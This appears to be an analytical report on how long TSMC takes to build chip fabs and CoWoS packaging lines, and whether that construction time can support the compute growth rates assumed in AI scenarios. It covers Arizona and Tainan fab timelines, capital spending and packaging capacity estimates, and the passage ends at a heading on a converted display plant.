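# Construction times for chip fabs, packaging lines and memory plants, and the growth rates that AI scenarios assume

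## How an AI chip is made, and how to test a growth rate against construction time

An AI accelerator is a chip package for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Scenarios of how AI might develop usually assume an annual growth rate for the supply of computing power from these chips. The chips come from a small number of very expensive factories that take years to build, so a plant that opens in 2028 will usually have been ordered in 2025 or 2026. For at least the next few years, one can therefore check an assumed growth rate against existing plants, plants under construction and the time it takes to add more.

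TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which makes chips that other companies design, owns most of the relevant factories. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI and its inputs, gives a central estimate of 90% for TSMC's share of world capacity for logic chips at 5 nanometres and below.

### From wafer to accelerator

An AI chip's logic dies and memory are made separately, at the same time. In its fabs, or chipmaking plants, TSMC prints processor circuits onto 12-inch silicon wafers and cuts each wafer into dozens of logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Current accelerators use dies from two generations of manufacturing process, or nodes, called N5 (5 nanometres) and N3 (3 nanometres). Memory makers such as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron stack DRAM chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the logic die and feeds it data.

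A packaging line then joins the dies and the memory. TSMC places them side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin layer of wiring, and mounts the assembly on a substrate. It calls this process Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate, or CoWoS. Epoch AI explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between logic and memory for a modern AI chip. A designer who runs short of CoWoS capacity therefore cannot switch to conventional packaging.

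Every accelerator needs all three inputs, and the number of finished accelerators is therefore the smallest of three numbers:

accelerators = min (those the logic dies allow, those the HBM allows, those the packaging lines allow)

Adding capacity at a stage that isn't a bottleneck produces more inventory but no more accelerators. Each step also loses some output. In the model behind Epoch AI's estimates, typically 50 to 85% of the dies on an advanced wafer work, and 95 to 99% of packages succeed in the mature version of CoWoS. When a package fails, the logic dies and memory in it are lost too.

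The scarcest stage of production has changed more than once. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took 98% of CoWoS supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next quarter. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and the four designers' share fell to 84% by the end of 2025. Their share of the world's HBM rose from about two thirds through 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025, partly because newer chips use more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, up from 80 in its H100, so the same supply of memory equips fewer than a third as many chips. The single-quarter figures are uncertain because they depend on guesses about when chips in inventory used up their components, but the direction of the changes fits what the suppliers reported.

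In 2026 the reported bottleneck changed again. On TSMC's January earnings call (TSMC, 2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said customers had told him that silicon from TSMC was the bottleneck. In July he told analysts that packaging capacity was tight enough to limit his customers' growth (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). A supplier has some interest in talking up demand, but the July remark is more believable because Wei made it while welcoming a rival's packaging technology.

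AI can expand for a while at the logic stage by taking wafers from other products, but there is little packaging or memory capacity left for it to take. In 2025 the four designers accounted for about 87% of CoWoS capacity and 90% of the HBM market by value, but only about 10% of advanced logic wafers. (Another Epoch AI page gives slightly different figures: over 90% for packaging and memory, and about 12% for logic.) Most of the other wafers went into phones, computers and similar products, and Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers than all four AI designers together.

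### What a lead time consists of

Once the plants exist, the steps after a logic wafer leaves the fab take weeks. Epoch AI assumes that the finished accelerator ships about ten weeks after the wafer leaves the fab and about eight weeks after the chip enters packaging. Adding a plant takes longer. The lead time runs from the decision to add capacity to the first volume production from it, and consists of several partly overlapping stages.

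Design and permits follow the decision. *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, from Tom's Hardware, gives regional figures from Exyte, which designs and builds chip plants. Permits and design take 14 to 20 months in the United States and 6 to 13 in Taiwan. Construction starts before the design work ends. In the United States it starts in month 14 and lasts 24 months, for a total of 38 months. In Taiwan it starts in month 6 and lasts 13 months, for a total of 19. Tom's Hardware attributes the gap to slow permits and to American sites that do not work around the clock.

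Builders first put up the shell and then fit out the cleanroom, the space whose air is clean enough for chipmaking. Once the cleanroom passes its checks, the trade calls the building "ready for equipment". JE Dunn, a construction firm, counts tool installation as a separate phase that comes after this. Semiconductor Digest describes a big fab as a cleanroom of 40,000 square metres with 2,000 process tools, each with about 50 connections for power, gases, chemicals and so on. Hamling's *Tooling up the CHIPS Act* describes the owner's job as procuring, receiving, installing and qualifying hundreds of tools at the same time.

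Qualification means showing that the tools, and then the whole process, produce chips that meet specification, and that customers accept them. Volume production begins only after qualification, at first on a small scale. Ramp-up is the time from the start of volume production to full output.

In January 2026, TSMC's Arizona site had a fab at nearly every one of these points. The first had been in volume production since late 2024. The second had a finished building, and tools were due to move in during the year. The third was under construction, and TSMC was still applying for permits for the fourth. TSMC had already brought forward the schedule for the second fab, but volume production there was due in the second half of 2027, still about a year and a half away even though the building was complete.

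Wei's rule of thumb for the whole sequence, given in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), was two to three years to build a fab and another one to two to ramp it up. Exyte's figure of 19 months for Taiwan is shorter, possibly because the two figures use different end points. In July Wei also spoke of five to seven years, but that includes developing a new process technology from scratch. His earlier figure is the right one for adding capacity on a node that already works. Packaging lines can take much less time than fabs, particularly where a building already exists.

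### Capacity, output and stock

Statements about chip supply mix up four quantities that can grow at very different rates.

Capacity is what a line can process per month at a given date, and industry analysts usually report it for the end of a year. Output is what the line produces over a period. While a line is growing, its output over the year is well below twelve times its December capacity. The benchmarks that Epoch AI uses put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Twelve times the midpoint for December 2025 is 840,000 wafers, but if capacity rose steadily through the year, as Epoch AI assumes, the lines could have processed only about 645,000.

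The compute produced in a year is the total processing power of the accelerators made that year. A common unit is the H100-equivalent, the performance of one Nvidia H100. The compute stock is the total processing power of all accelerators still working at a given date, including those made in earlier years.

The difference between yearly production and stock is the one most likely to mislead. Suppose the world starts a year with a stock of 10 million H100-equivalents and makes another 10 million during it. The stock has doubled. If factories make 10 million again the following year, the stock grows by only half; to double it again, they have to make 20 million. A single year in which the stock doubles therefore doesn't show whether production grew. The growth rates of stock and production converge only when growth continues at the same rate for several years (leaving aside the chips that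 owners retire). Factories supply the yearly production, so a scenario's growth in stock has to be converted to growth in production before it can be compared with construction times.

There is a second conversion. Plants supply area: square millimetres of finished logic silicon, with the memory and packaging to match. How much computing each square millimetre does depends on the design of the chip and on the node. So:

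growth in compute produced = growth in chip area × improvement in performance per unit of area

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, assumes that computing power grows by a factor of 2.25 each year. If performance per unit of area rose by 36% a year, chip area would have to grow by a factor of 1.65 a year, since 1.65 × 1.36 is about 2.25. If performance per unit of area didn't improve, factories would have to supply the whole increase by making more chip area.

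Performance per chip is a poor guide to that second factor. Wei remarked in January that successive Nvidia generations had almost doubled or tripled in performance, but Nvidia's Blackwell generation puts several logic chiplets into one package, so part of the gain comes from using more silicon. New nodes add only modest gains. TSMC expects its A14 process, due in volume production in 2028, to fit close to 20% more circuitry into the same area than N2, which entered volume production at the end of 2025, and to run 10 to 15% faster at the same power. Together, these improvements would multiply performance by at most 1.4 over roughly three years, even ignoring the extra heat. The rest has to come from chip design. Gains from a new node also depend on construction, because making that node requires new or converted fabs.

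### The test

Let C be the capacity installed today, g the factor by which it has to grow each year, and L the lead time in years. In L years the world needs C × g^L. Nothing that anyone orders after today can open before then. So everything that separates today's capacity from the capacity needed in L years must already be on order or under construction:

capacity on order = C × g^L − C = C × (g^L − 1)

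Two scenarios that reach the same capacity after L years need the same backlog, even if one grows steadily and the other grows slowly at first and then in a burst.

If capacity doubles every year and the lead time is three years, g^L − 1 is 2^3 − 1, or seven, so companies must always have seven times the installed capacity on order. If the lead time is nine months, as it might be for a line that only needs tools in an existing building, they must have 2^0.75 − 1, or 0.68, times the installed capacity on order.

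| Growth per year | Lead time 9 months | Lead time 2 years | Lead time 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 times | 0.46 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 2 times | 0.68 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 2.25 times | 0.84 | 4.1 | 10.4 |

*Capacity that must be on order, as a multiple of installed capacity.*

Of the seven units of capacity, one opens in the coming year, two in the year after and four in the third year. Companies ordered those four in the past twelve months. So if capacity doubles every year and the lead time is three years, companies have to place orders in a single year for four times the capacity now running.

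Each stage needs its own g as well as its own L in the formula. For example, HBM has to grow faster than logic area if designers keep putting more memory beside each die. For logic, the installed capacity in the formula is only the part that AI chips use, which was about a tenth of all advanced logic capacity in 2025. Seven times that part is about 70% of the 2025 total. Building that much would be a huge programme, but it is more plausible than building seven times TSMC's capacity, and wafers now made for other customers could in principle cover some of it.

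Such reserves are slack, meaning capacity to make more AI chips without building new plants. TSMC listed the main sources in April 2026. It was converting N5 tools to N3, raising productivity to get more wafers out of existing fabs, and shifting work between nodes. Converting N5 tools may move capacity from one AI accelerator to another, because Nvidia's B200 and B300 are N5-family chips.

For any date up to L years away, output cannot exceed committed capacity (what companies have installed, under construction or on firm order) plus slack. A scenario that requires more output than that depends on factories that nobody has ordered and that can no longer open in time.

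Beyond L years, the question is whether somebody places the order by the target date minus the lead time and the ramp-up. If a scenario needs a new fab at full output in January 2030, Wei's slower figures of three years to build and two to ramp up mean the order had to be placed by January 2025. With the faster figures of two years to build and one to ramp up, the deadline is January 2027. The fab will produce some chips during its ramp-up, so a scenario that needs only part of its output can allow a later order. But if the lead time is nine months, a lack of orders for 2030 isn't evidence either way, because nobody has a reason to place them yet.

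TSMC's management reasons similarly. In January 2026 the company planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on capital investment that year, and an analyst asked whether that would balance supply and demand in 2027. Wei answered that the spending would contribute "almost none" in 2026 and a little in 2027, and that he was looking to supply in 2028 and 2029. TSMC was relying on productivity for 2026 and 2027. The company has since raised the budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, but by Wei's account that money will also mostly affect supply from 2028.

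### Where the test can go wrong

Capacity on order, the quantity on the left of the formula, is hard to observe. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, and in July 2026 it declined to give a figure for its capital spending over the next three years. Announcement dates are a poor substitute for order dates. In April the company announced a new N3 fab in Tainan, with volume production in the first half of 2027, about a year later. A fab takes two to three years to build, so TSMC must have decided to build this one, or at least started work on the building, well before the announcement. A count of announced plants will therefore tend to miss some capacity that is already on order. TSMC also said, in remarks reproduced by SemiWiki, that it now engages with customers at least two to three years in advance, which is consistent with this.

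Adding up the customers' plans doesn't solve this, because each chief executive plans to win and they cannot all win. Wei told analysts in July that he believed every customer was telling him the truth about its demand, but that these figures did not add up to the true total.

Announcements can also overstate capacity. In July, when TSMC added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, Wei spoke of perhaps four or more additional fabs but declined to give a firm schedule, because it would depend on the market and customer demand. Without dates, that investment is not committed capacity. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the company's October call, reports Wei's count of nearly 25 projects under way worldwide, along with plans for 13 plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. The two counts don't match, and neither includes capacity in wafers per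 month.

Plans for a given building change too. In January 2026 TSMC had not yet decided which technology its second fab in Japan would use. By April it planned to make it an N3 fab, with volume production in 2028. The date for the second Arizona fab moved from "second half of 2027" to the third quarter of that year, and in October the company added another N3 fab in Tainan for the first half of 2028. So far in 2026 the revisions have mostly brought capacity forward or added to it, as one would expect while demand exceeds supply. In a downturn they would presumably delay or reduce capacity.

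The lead time is the most serious uncertainty because the backlog grows exponentially with it. If capacity doubles every year, Exyte's 38 months for an American fab implies a backlog of eight times installed capacity, while its 19 months for a Taiwanese fab implies a backlog of twice installed capacity. It looks as if governments and builders could reduce some of that difference with faster permits and round-the-clock work. In Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, the company's technology chief, Herbert Blaschitz, also proposes building a digital model of the plant to find problems before construction starts. A scenario can pass the test by assuming that plants will go up faster than they do now, but it should then specify which part of the lead time gets shorter, and how.

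## How long TSMC takes to build a leading-edge fab

In Taiwan, TSMC probably takes about two and a half years from deciding to build a fab to starting volume production, if the process already works. Its first Arizona fab took about four and a half years, and the second will take slightly longer if it stays on its current schedule. The Taiwanese figure is an estimate because TSMC rarely discloses when it decides to build a fab. Published averages don't provide a firm figure either, because each uses different start and end points.

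### The Arizona and Tainan fabs

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and planned to start production there in 2024. Construction began in April 2021, and the first tools arrived in December 2022. In July 2023 the company delayed production to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install chipmaking equipment. Volume production began in late 2024, ahead of the revised date. The fab runs a 4-nanometre process, a generation older than N3, so its schedule is a close but inexact guide to leading-edge construction times.

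When the first tools arrived in December 2022, TSMC said it had started building a second fab next door, for N3, with production due in 2026. The building was complete by January 2026. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the fourth quarter of 2026 for the start of tool installation. In mid-October Wei told analysts that tools were moving in and that volume production would begin in the third quarter of 2027, more than four and a half years after the announcement.

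Not all of that time should be counted as construction. TSMC finished the second building at least eight months before it started to equip it. It may have spent some of that interval on the cleanroom and its supply lines, since "construction complete" can describe a building that isn't yet ready for equipment. But TSMC also chooses when to equip a building, and it brought the schedule forward once its American customers wanted more. It plans to go from tool installation to volume production in less than a year, which took almost two years at the first fab.

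The N3 fab that TSMC announced for Tainan in April 2026 is due to start volume production roughly 9 to 14 months after its announcement. The one it announced for Tainan in October is due to start roughly 15 to 20 months after its announcement.

| Fab | Announced | Building | Tools move in | First volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first (4 nm) | May 2020 | Begun April 2021 | December 2022 | Late 2024 |
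| Arizona, second (N3) | December 2022 | Complete by January 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) |
| Tainan, added N3 fab | April 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | First half of 2027 (planned) |
| Tainan, further N3 fab | October 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | First half of 2028 (planned) |

*Milestones of four TSMC fabs, as of October 2026.*

TSMC must have begun work on both well before the announcements. Judging by the construction times below, it probably started planning the first between mid-2024 and early 2025, and the second between mid-2025 and early 2026. In 2026 it may have decided only which process to put into a building it was going to need anyway, as with its second fab in Japan.

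TSMC announced its Arizona fabs at or before groundbreaking, so the time from announcement to production there is close to the full lead time. In Tainan, that time covers only the last part of the lead time.

### What the published figures count

*No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), by John VerWey of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the broadest statistic. It found that 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, to go from groundbreaking to production. That period includes tool installation and qualification, but not the design and permitting that come before groundbreaking. The average also combines leading-edge fabs with many smaller and simpler ones.

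Exyte's figures of 19 months for Taiwan and 38 months for the United States start earlier, with design and permits. They presumably end when the building is ready for tools, because Exyte builds plants but does not run them.

In April 2026, Wei said it takes "two to three years to build a new fab", without defining when that period starts. He was answering questions about how long the shortage would last and about a possible new competitor, Elon Musk's Terafab project, and he repeated that there were "no shortcuts". A chief executive answering such questions has reason to make chipmaking sound slow, but his range is close to what the other figures imply.

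The longer figures Wei gave in July, "more than five years" in general and five to seven years for A14, also include the time needed to develop the technology and the product. If A14 enters volume production in 2028 as planned, TSMC must have started on it in about 2021 to 2023. Wei gave a similar figure for customers who want to move a chip design to a different manufacturer.

| Figure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length |
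|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, 635 fabs | Groundbreaking | Production | 22 months |
| Exyte, Taiwan | Design and permits | End of construction | 19 months |
| Exyte, United States | Design and permits | End of construction | 38 months |
| Wei, April 2026 | Not defined | New fab built | 2 to 3 years |
| Wei, April 2026 | New fab built | Full output | 1 to 2 years more |
| Wei, July 2026 | Technology development | High-volume production | More than 5 years |

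Exyte's figures leave out the time between the arrival of tools and volume production, which is about nine months to a year in the plan for the second Arizona fab. Adding it gives a lead time of 28 to 31 months from the start of design for a Taiwanese fab and 47 to 50 months for an American one. The usual range of two to four years comes from these totals. The lower end applies to Taiwan or to a site that already has its permits, and the upper end applies to the United States.

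Exyte allows 13 months for construction in Taiwan, and adding nine months for tools gives 22 months from groundbreaking to production. The CSET average, a rough check, is also 22 months. The same calculation for the United States gives 33 to 36 months. The first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from groundbreaking, at least half a year longer, and slow tool installation more than accounts for the difference.

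Including the tools also raises the backlog companies need to double capacity every year. In Taiwan it rises from twice the installed capacity to four or five times, and in the United States from 8 times to between 14 and 17 times.

### Where the time goes

In Exyte's schedule for a fab in Taiwan that will use a process TSMC already runs, construction overlaps with design for up to seven months and ends in month 19. TSMC then moves in tools, connects them and qualifies the line, and volume production starts between month 28 and month 31.

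The physical work has to happen in that order because tools cannot go into a building until its air is clean, and engineers cannot qualify a process until the tools are connected. In a large fab the steps can overlap a little, because the owner can equip one part of the cleanroom while builders finish another. But adding money or workers to one step doesn't remove the wait for the step before it.

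Other work runs alongside construction. TSMC orders tools long before the cleanroom is ready, and suppliers build them while the shell goes up. Customers design their chips during the same period. For N3, they don't have to wait for test chips from the new fab, because the process has been in volume production since late 2022 and many of the products already exist. For a new process, TSMC develops the technology while it prepares the buildings. It plans to start trial production (which the industry calls risk production) of A14 in 2027, and according to 张 it has already begun preparing capacity. This work overlaps, so the five to seven years that a process takes in total aren't added to the construction time of each fab.

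Starting to build now is also a bet that A14 will be ready on time. If TSMC waited to build until risk production had shown that A14 works, volume production would slip from 2028 to about 2030. Building now risks leaving it with expensive buildings for a process that is late. TSMC can reduce that risk by giving a building to another process, as it apparently did when it expanded N3, but it cannot recover time lost by starting too late.

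A newly opened fab adds little output at first, even when demand is strong and yield is good, as was the case with TSMC's N2 process. TSMC started volume production of N2 at the end of 2025, in several fab phases in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. In the first quarter of 2026, N2 was still too small to appear in the company's breakdown of wafer revenue. It reached 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter and 8% in the third. Part of the initial delay is the time that wafers spend in the fab and in stock before TSMC sells them, and TSMC attributed a rise in its inventory in the second quarter mainly to N2.

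Growth was much faster in the later quarters. N2 revenue roughly tripled between the second and third quarters, while total revenue rose from $40.2 billion to $46.7 billion. The very high growth rates during a ramp-up are therefore a poor guide to how much capacity the whole company is adding. Several fabs and a new process ramped up together, so these figures don't isolate the ramp-up of a single fab. But they do suggest that a fab starting volume production in the third quarter of 2027, such as the second one in Arizona, will add little to the chip supply before 2028.

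Including the one to two years Wei gives for the ramp-up, a Taiwanese fab takes about three and a half to four and a half years from the start of design to full output, and an American fab takes five to six years.

### Why Taiwan is faster

Exyte's schedules for Taiwan and the United States differ by 19 months. Construction in Taiwan starts eight months earlier, because permits and the first part of the design take less time, and it lasts 13 months instead of 24. So even if American authorities granted permits as quickly as Taiwanese ones, the 11-month difference in construction time would remain, which is more than half of the gap. Taiwanese crews work around the clock, which explains some of that difference.

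TSMC's experience in Arizona adds another reason, a shortage of experienced tool installers, which Exyte's figures probably don't include. Tools are hard to install, and Taiwan has thousands of people who have done it before in nearly identical fabs. Arizona had few, which delayed the first fab after the building was ready for its first tools. This disadvantage should shrink as the site grows. In April Wei said that TSMC had gained a lot of experience there and was much more confident than a year earlier. The second fab's production date is still a forecast, and it depends on Wei being right, because the plan allows less than a year between moving in tools and starting production.

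New fabs in Taiwan also tend to join existing sites. The additional N3 fabs in Tainan are in a cluster that already makes N3 wafers, so engineers can move between buildings and compare a new line with a working one. TSMC reserves land in Taiwan for its newest process first, because it considers close work with its research teams essential to the ramp-up.

Land is therefore one limit on how much TSMC can build at Taiwanese speed. The company used to stop adding capacity to a process once it reached the planned amount, then move on to the next process. It is now adding N3 capacity beyond the planned amount, and two of the first three additional N3 fabs are in Arizona and Japan. It is also winding down two old fabs for 6-inch and 8-inch wafers and plans to use the space to support leading-edge production.

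TSMC's average lead time gets longer as it builds a larger share of its new plants abroad. Of the 18 or 19 plants in its October plans, five or six are overseas. If the foreign plants took 48 months and the Taiwanese ones 30, the average would be about 35 months. This figure is illustrative, because the plans include packaging plants, which take less time to build, and sites in Japan, which may be quicker than those in Arizona.

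### Lithography tools

A leading-edge fab cannot start production without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which print the finest patterns on the wafer and which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. If the scanners arrive after the building is finished, their delivery date determines when the fab opens. TSMC tries to avoid this by agreeing its needs with suppliers well in advance. In July its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said the company did not foresee any bottlenecks to its expansion plans, though Wei complained that month about paying inflated prices for tools. In October, according to 张, Huang repeated that TSMC was planning ahead with its suppliers but described the supply of equipment as tight. An analyst on the July call noted that ASML had just announced an expansion of its EUV capacity for 2028. The extra scanners would still need installing and qualifying, so they would add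 few wafers before 2029. TSMC's existing plans probably don't depend on them. A much faster plan would need them, and TSMC would have to compete for them with Samsung, Intel and any newcomer. TSMC doesn't have to wait for the next generation of scanner, High-NA EUV, which it plans to adopt only from 2030.

### What TSMC has committed to

As of October, TSMC has nearly 20 plants in development, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). The summary by 张 gives nearly 25, but the transcript in the same article gives nearly 20. The lower figure is more likely to be correct because it also matches the count of 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six overseas. The total includes packaging plants, but TSMC has not disclosed how many of the plants are for packaging.

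According to a widely repeated count, TSMC is building nine fab phases a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an earlier average of four. A phase is one section of a larger site, with its own cleanroom. TSMC did not repeat that count on its April or July calls, so it is best treated as approximate. If the count is exact and the phases are of similar size, TSMC is adding somewhat more than twice as much capacity each year as it used to, which is different from total capacity growing by a factor of 2.25 each year. If TSMC kept building nine phases a year, its percentage growth would fall every year, because it would be adding the same amount to a larger total.

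Besides the N3 fabs in Tainan and Arizona, TSMC plans its second fab in Japan and the start of A14 for 2028, and two variants of A14 for 2029. N2 continues to ramp up in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung.

Chen reports that tools will move into TSMC's third Arizona fab in September 2027. If the fab then takes as long as the second one to reach volume production, it will do so between June and September 2028. TSMC had begun to prepare the site for the fourth fab by July 2026. Exyte's figures of 24 months for construction and another nine to twelve for tools would put first production there in the spring or summer of 2029 at the earliest.

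The later plans are much less firm. TSMC's total planned investment in Arizona is now $265 billion, but the extra plants it promised in July still have no dates, and some of them are for packaging. In October he said TSMC had sent teams to look at sites in Texas. If the company decided in January 2027 to build there, and the fab took the usual time for an American one, the first wafers would come around the end of 2030.

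Spending is a better sign of commitment than a count of fabs, because TSMC has to pay for buildings and tools before it can use them. It spent $101 billion on capital investment from 2023 to 2025, or just under $34 billion a year. For 2026 it has budgeted $60 billion to $64 billion, almost twice that average, with 70 to 80% ($42 billion to $51 billion) going to advanced processes. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) confirms that the company kept this budget in October.

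TSMC had spent $40.6 billion of the budget by the end of September. To reach the lower end of the range, it has to spend over $19 billion in the last quarter, about 40% more than in the third. Payments for tools and buildings are uneven, so needing such a large increase isn't necessarily a warning sign, but a shortfall would suggest that deliveries or construction are running late.

TSMC has not published a budget for 2027. In July Huang said he expected spending over the next three years to be "even more significantly higher" than over the past three. 张 cites 2027 forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an average of $75 billion from a Bloomberg survey. These forecasts are 21 to 45% above the middle of this year's range.

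If capacity grows at a constant percentage, the amount that TSMC adds each year has to grow at the same percentage. To expand by 70% every year, a company would therefore have to raise its spending by about 70% a year, unless each unit of capacity became cheaper. At present, capacity is becoming more expensive. Wei named inflation in tool prices as the second reason for the higher 2026 budget, after demand. The spending forecasts for 2027 may turn out too low, as such forecasts recently have, but they are well short of what sustained 70% growth in total capacity would require.

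### Growth in N2 and growth in all advanced wafers

TSMC plans to expand the capacity of its N2 family by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, according to a chart it showed at its 2026 technology symposium. In the same chart, the combined capacity of N3 and N5 grows by 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. When a Goldman Sachs analyst asked in July whether the figures still held, Wei answered, "now is bigger." In October he said that the annual capacity of the N2 family would more than double in 2027.

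Growth of 70% a year for two years multiplies capacity by 2.9. If N2 capacity doubled in 2027, it would need to grow by only another 45% in 2028 to reach the level in the chart, so the October figure alone doesn't show that TSMC has raised its target for 2028. TSMC may have moved some of the growth from 2028 to 2027, although Wei's answer in July suggests that it has raised the target as well.

Either way, N2 starts from a small base. Total growth is the average of the growth of each part, weighted by its size:

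growth factor of the total = N2's share × N2's growth factor + the remaining share × its growth factor

TSMC doesn't publish its capacity by process, but revenue gives a rough idea. In the third quarter of 2026, N2 brought in 8% of wafer revenue, N3 33% and N5 28%, so N2 made up about 12% of the three combined. If N2 grows by 70% in a year and the other two by 25%, the total for wafers at 5 nanometres and below grows by about 30% (0.12 × 1.70 + 0.88 × 1.25 ≈ 1.30).

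Revenue share is an imperfect measure of the base. A wafer on the newest process normally sells for more than one on an older process, so 12% of revenue probably means less than 12% of wafers. But N2 capacity was rising quickly during the quarter, and its share at the end of 2026 will be higher. The result doesn't depend much on the exact share. If N2 made up a quarter of the total, the three processes together would grow by 36%. If N2 also doubled in 2027 instead of growing by 70%, they would grow by about 44%. With a share of 12%, N2 would have to grow fivefold in one year to lift the total by 70%.

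The 25% for N3 and N5 is an average over five years, and growth in 2027 could be faster because the new Tainan and Arizona fabs open that year and TSMC only recently decided to add the extra N3 capacity. But those fabs will spend most of 2027 early in their ramp-up. It therefore seems reasonable to expect TSMC's total capacity at 5 nanometres and below to grow by roughly 30 to 45% in 2027. The higher end would require N2 capacity both to start from a larger base and to double during the year.

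That range covers wafers for all customers. Phones take a large part of N2, so AI chips won't automatically get the growth in that process. But AI chip production can also grow faster than the total if it takes wafers from phones and computers, and TSMC seems to expect this. In January it forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow at an average annual rate in the mid to high 50s per cent through 2029, and in July Wei said the outlook had strengthened. Revenue can rise through higher prices as well as more wafers, so the forecast doesn't measure capacity. But if AI wafers grow anywhere near that fast while all advanced wafers grow by 30 to 45% a year, AI has to take a larger share of them each year.

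## How TSMC doubled its CoWoS capacity in 2024 and 2025

TSMC has expanded its packaging lines much faster than its fabs. According to the estimates that Epoch AI uses, CoWoS capacity rose almost fivefold in two years, from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. A new packaging plant takes TSMC one and a half to two years, but a line in an existing building can start production in little more than a year. Estimates in the Taiwanese press suggest that growth will slow to about 1.4 times a year after 2026, though TSMC still has time to order more capacity for 2028.

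The wafers in these figures are interposer wafers, which TSMC cuts into packages, not processor wafers. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 imply that the four big US designers used roughly three CoWoS wafers for every two logic wafers, because the interposer has to hold the memory as well.

### Capacity and output

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI relies on year-end estimates from the market-research firm TrendForce, the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES and SemiWiki.

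| Year | Capacity at year-end (wafers a month) | Midpoint | Growth in capacity | Output over the year (wafers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | 14,500 | | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 37,500 | 2.6 times | 312,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 70,000 | 1.9 times | 645,000 |

*CoWoS capacity and output. The output column assumes steady growth within each year and full use of the lines.*

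For 2024, output is 12 × (14,500 + 37,500) / 2, or 312,000 wafers.

TSMC said on its October 2024 earnings call that CoWoS capacity would double in 2024 and again in 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (2024). The estimates show that capacity more than doubled in 2024, since even the smallest increase consistent with them, from 16,000 to 35,000, is a factor of 2.2. For 2025 they imply growth by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, so TSMC may have fallen slightly short of doubling. Epoch AI describes a rise from about 39,000 to about 66,000 as a rough doubling, although that is a factor of 1.7.

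Output grew by a factor of 2.1 in 2025, slightly more than capacity did, because many of the lines TSMC added in 2024 ran for only part of that year but all of 2025. Output growth for 2024 can't be calculated because the series has no figure for the end of 2022.

Epoch AI's estimates of how many wafers each designer used provide a partly independent check, because they start from chip sales and package sizes. Nvidia's use rose from 187,000 wafers in 2024 to 377,000 in 2025, AMD's from 49,000 to 55,000 and Google's from 51,000 to 81,000. Together, the three used 1.8 times as many wafers in 2025 as in 2024. Idle capacity in 2025 probably explains some of the difference from 2.1, but the figure of 312,000 for 2024 may also be too low. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's 187,000 wafers made up 53.4% of the 2024 supply, which implies a total of about 350,000. With that total, output in 2025 was also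 1.8 times that of 2024. It is therefore fair, though perhaps a little generous, to say that output doubled in 2025.

The totals also combine lines for different versions of CoWoS, and spare capacity in one version is of little help to a chip designer that needs another. Google, AMD and Amazon use the older version, CoWoS-S. TSMC introduced CoWoS-L for Nvidia's multi-die Blackwell chips. In mid-2025, according to industry reports that Epoch AI cites, stocks of CoWoS-S were building up while CoWoS-L was still scarce.

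### Why packaging expands faster than wafer production

At its technology symposium in spring 2026, TSMC said it expected CoWoS capacity to grow by 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, more than three times the rate for N3 and N5 combined. CoWoS capacity can grow faster largely because the wiring on an interposer is far coarser than the transistors on a logic die. Even SoIC, TSMC's method for bonding dies directly on top of one another, has connections 6 micrometres apart, according to 张. The finest features on an N3 die measure tens of nanometres, more than a hundred times smaller.

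Packaging lines therefore don't need EUV scanners. They also need far fewer steps than a modern fab, which has roughly 5,000 according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026). Two Taiwanese companies, GPTC and Scientech, supply much of the equipment that cleans and etches the wafers. GPTC sells its tools to outside packaging companies (OSATs) as well as to TSMC.

Because packaging is coarser work than chipmaking, TSMC also has a wider choice of buildings. It can adapt another industry's plant or fit more lines into its existing packaging sites. It can also pass some steps to OSATs such as ASE and Amkor, so it doesn't have to build every line in full.

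The growth rates were also high because CoWoS capacity started low. In 2024 TSMC added about 23,000 wafers a month, which raised capacity 2.6 times. The larger addition in 2025, about 32,500 wafers a month, raised it only 1.9 times. All of TSMC's advanced packaging, including CoWoS, brought in 7 to 9% of its revenue in 2024, so doubling CoWoS capacity was a much smaller undertaking than doubling the fabs.

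### AP8, a converted display plant

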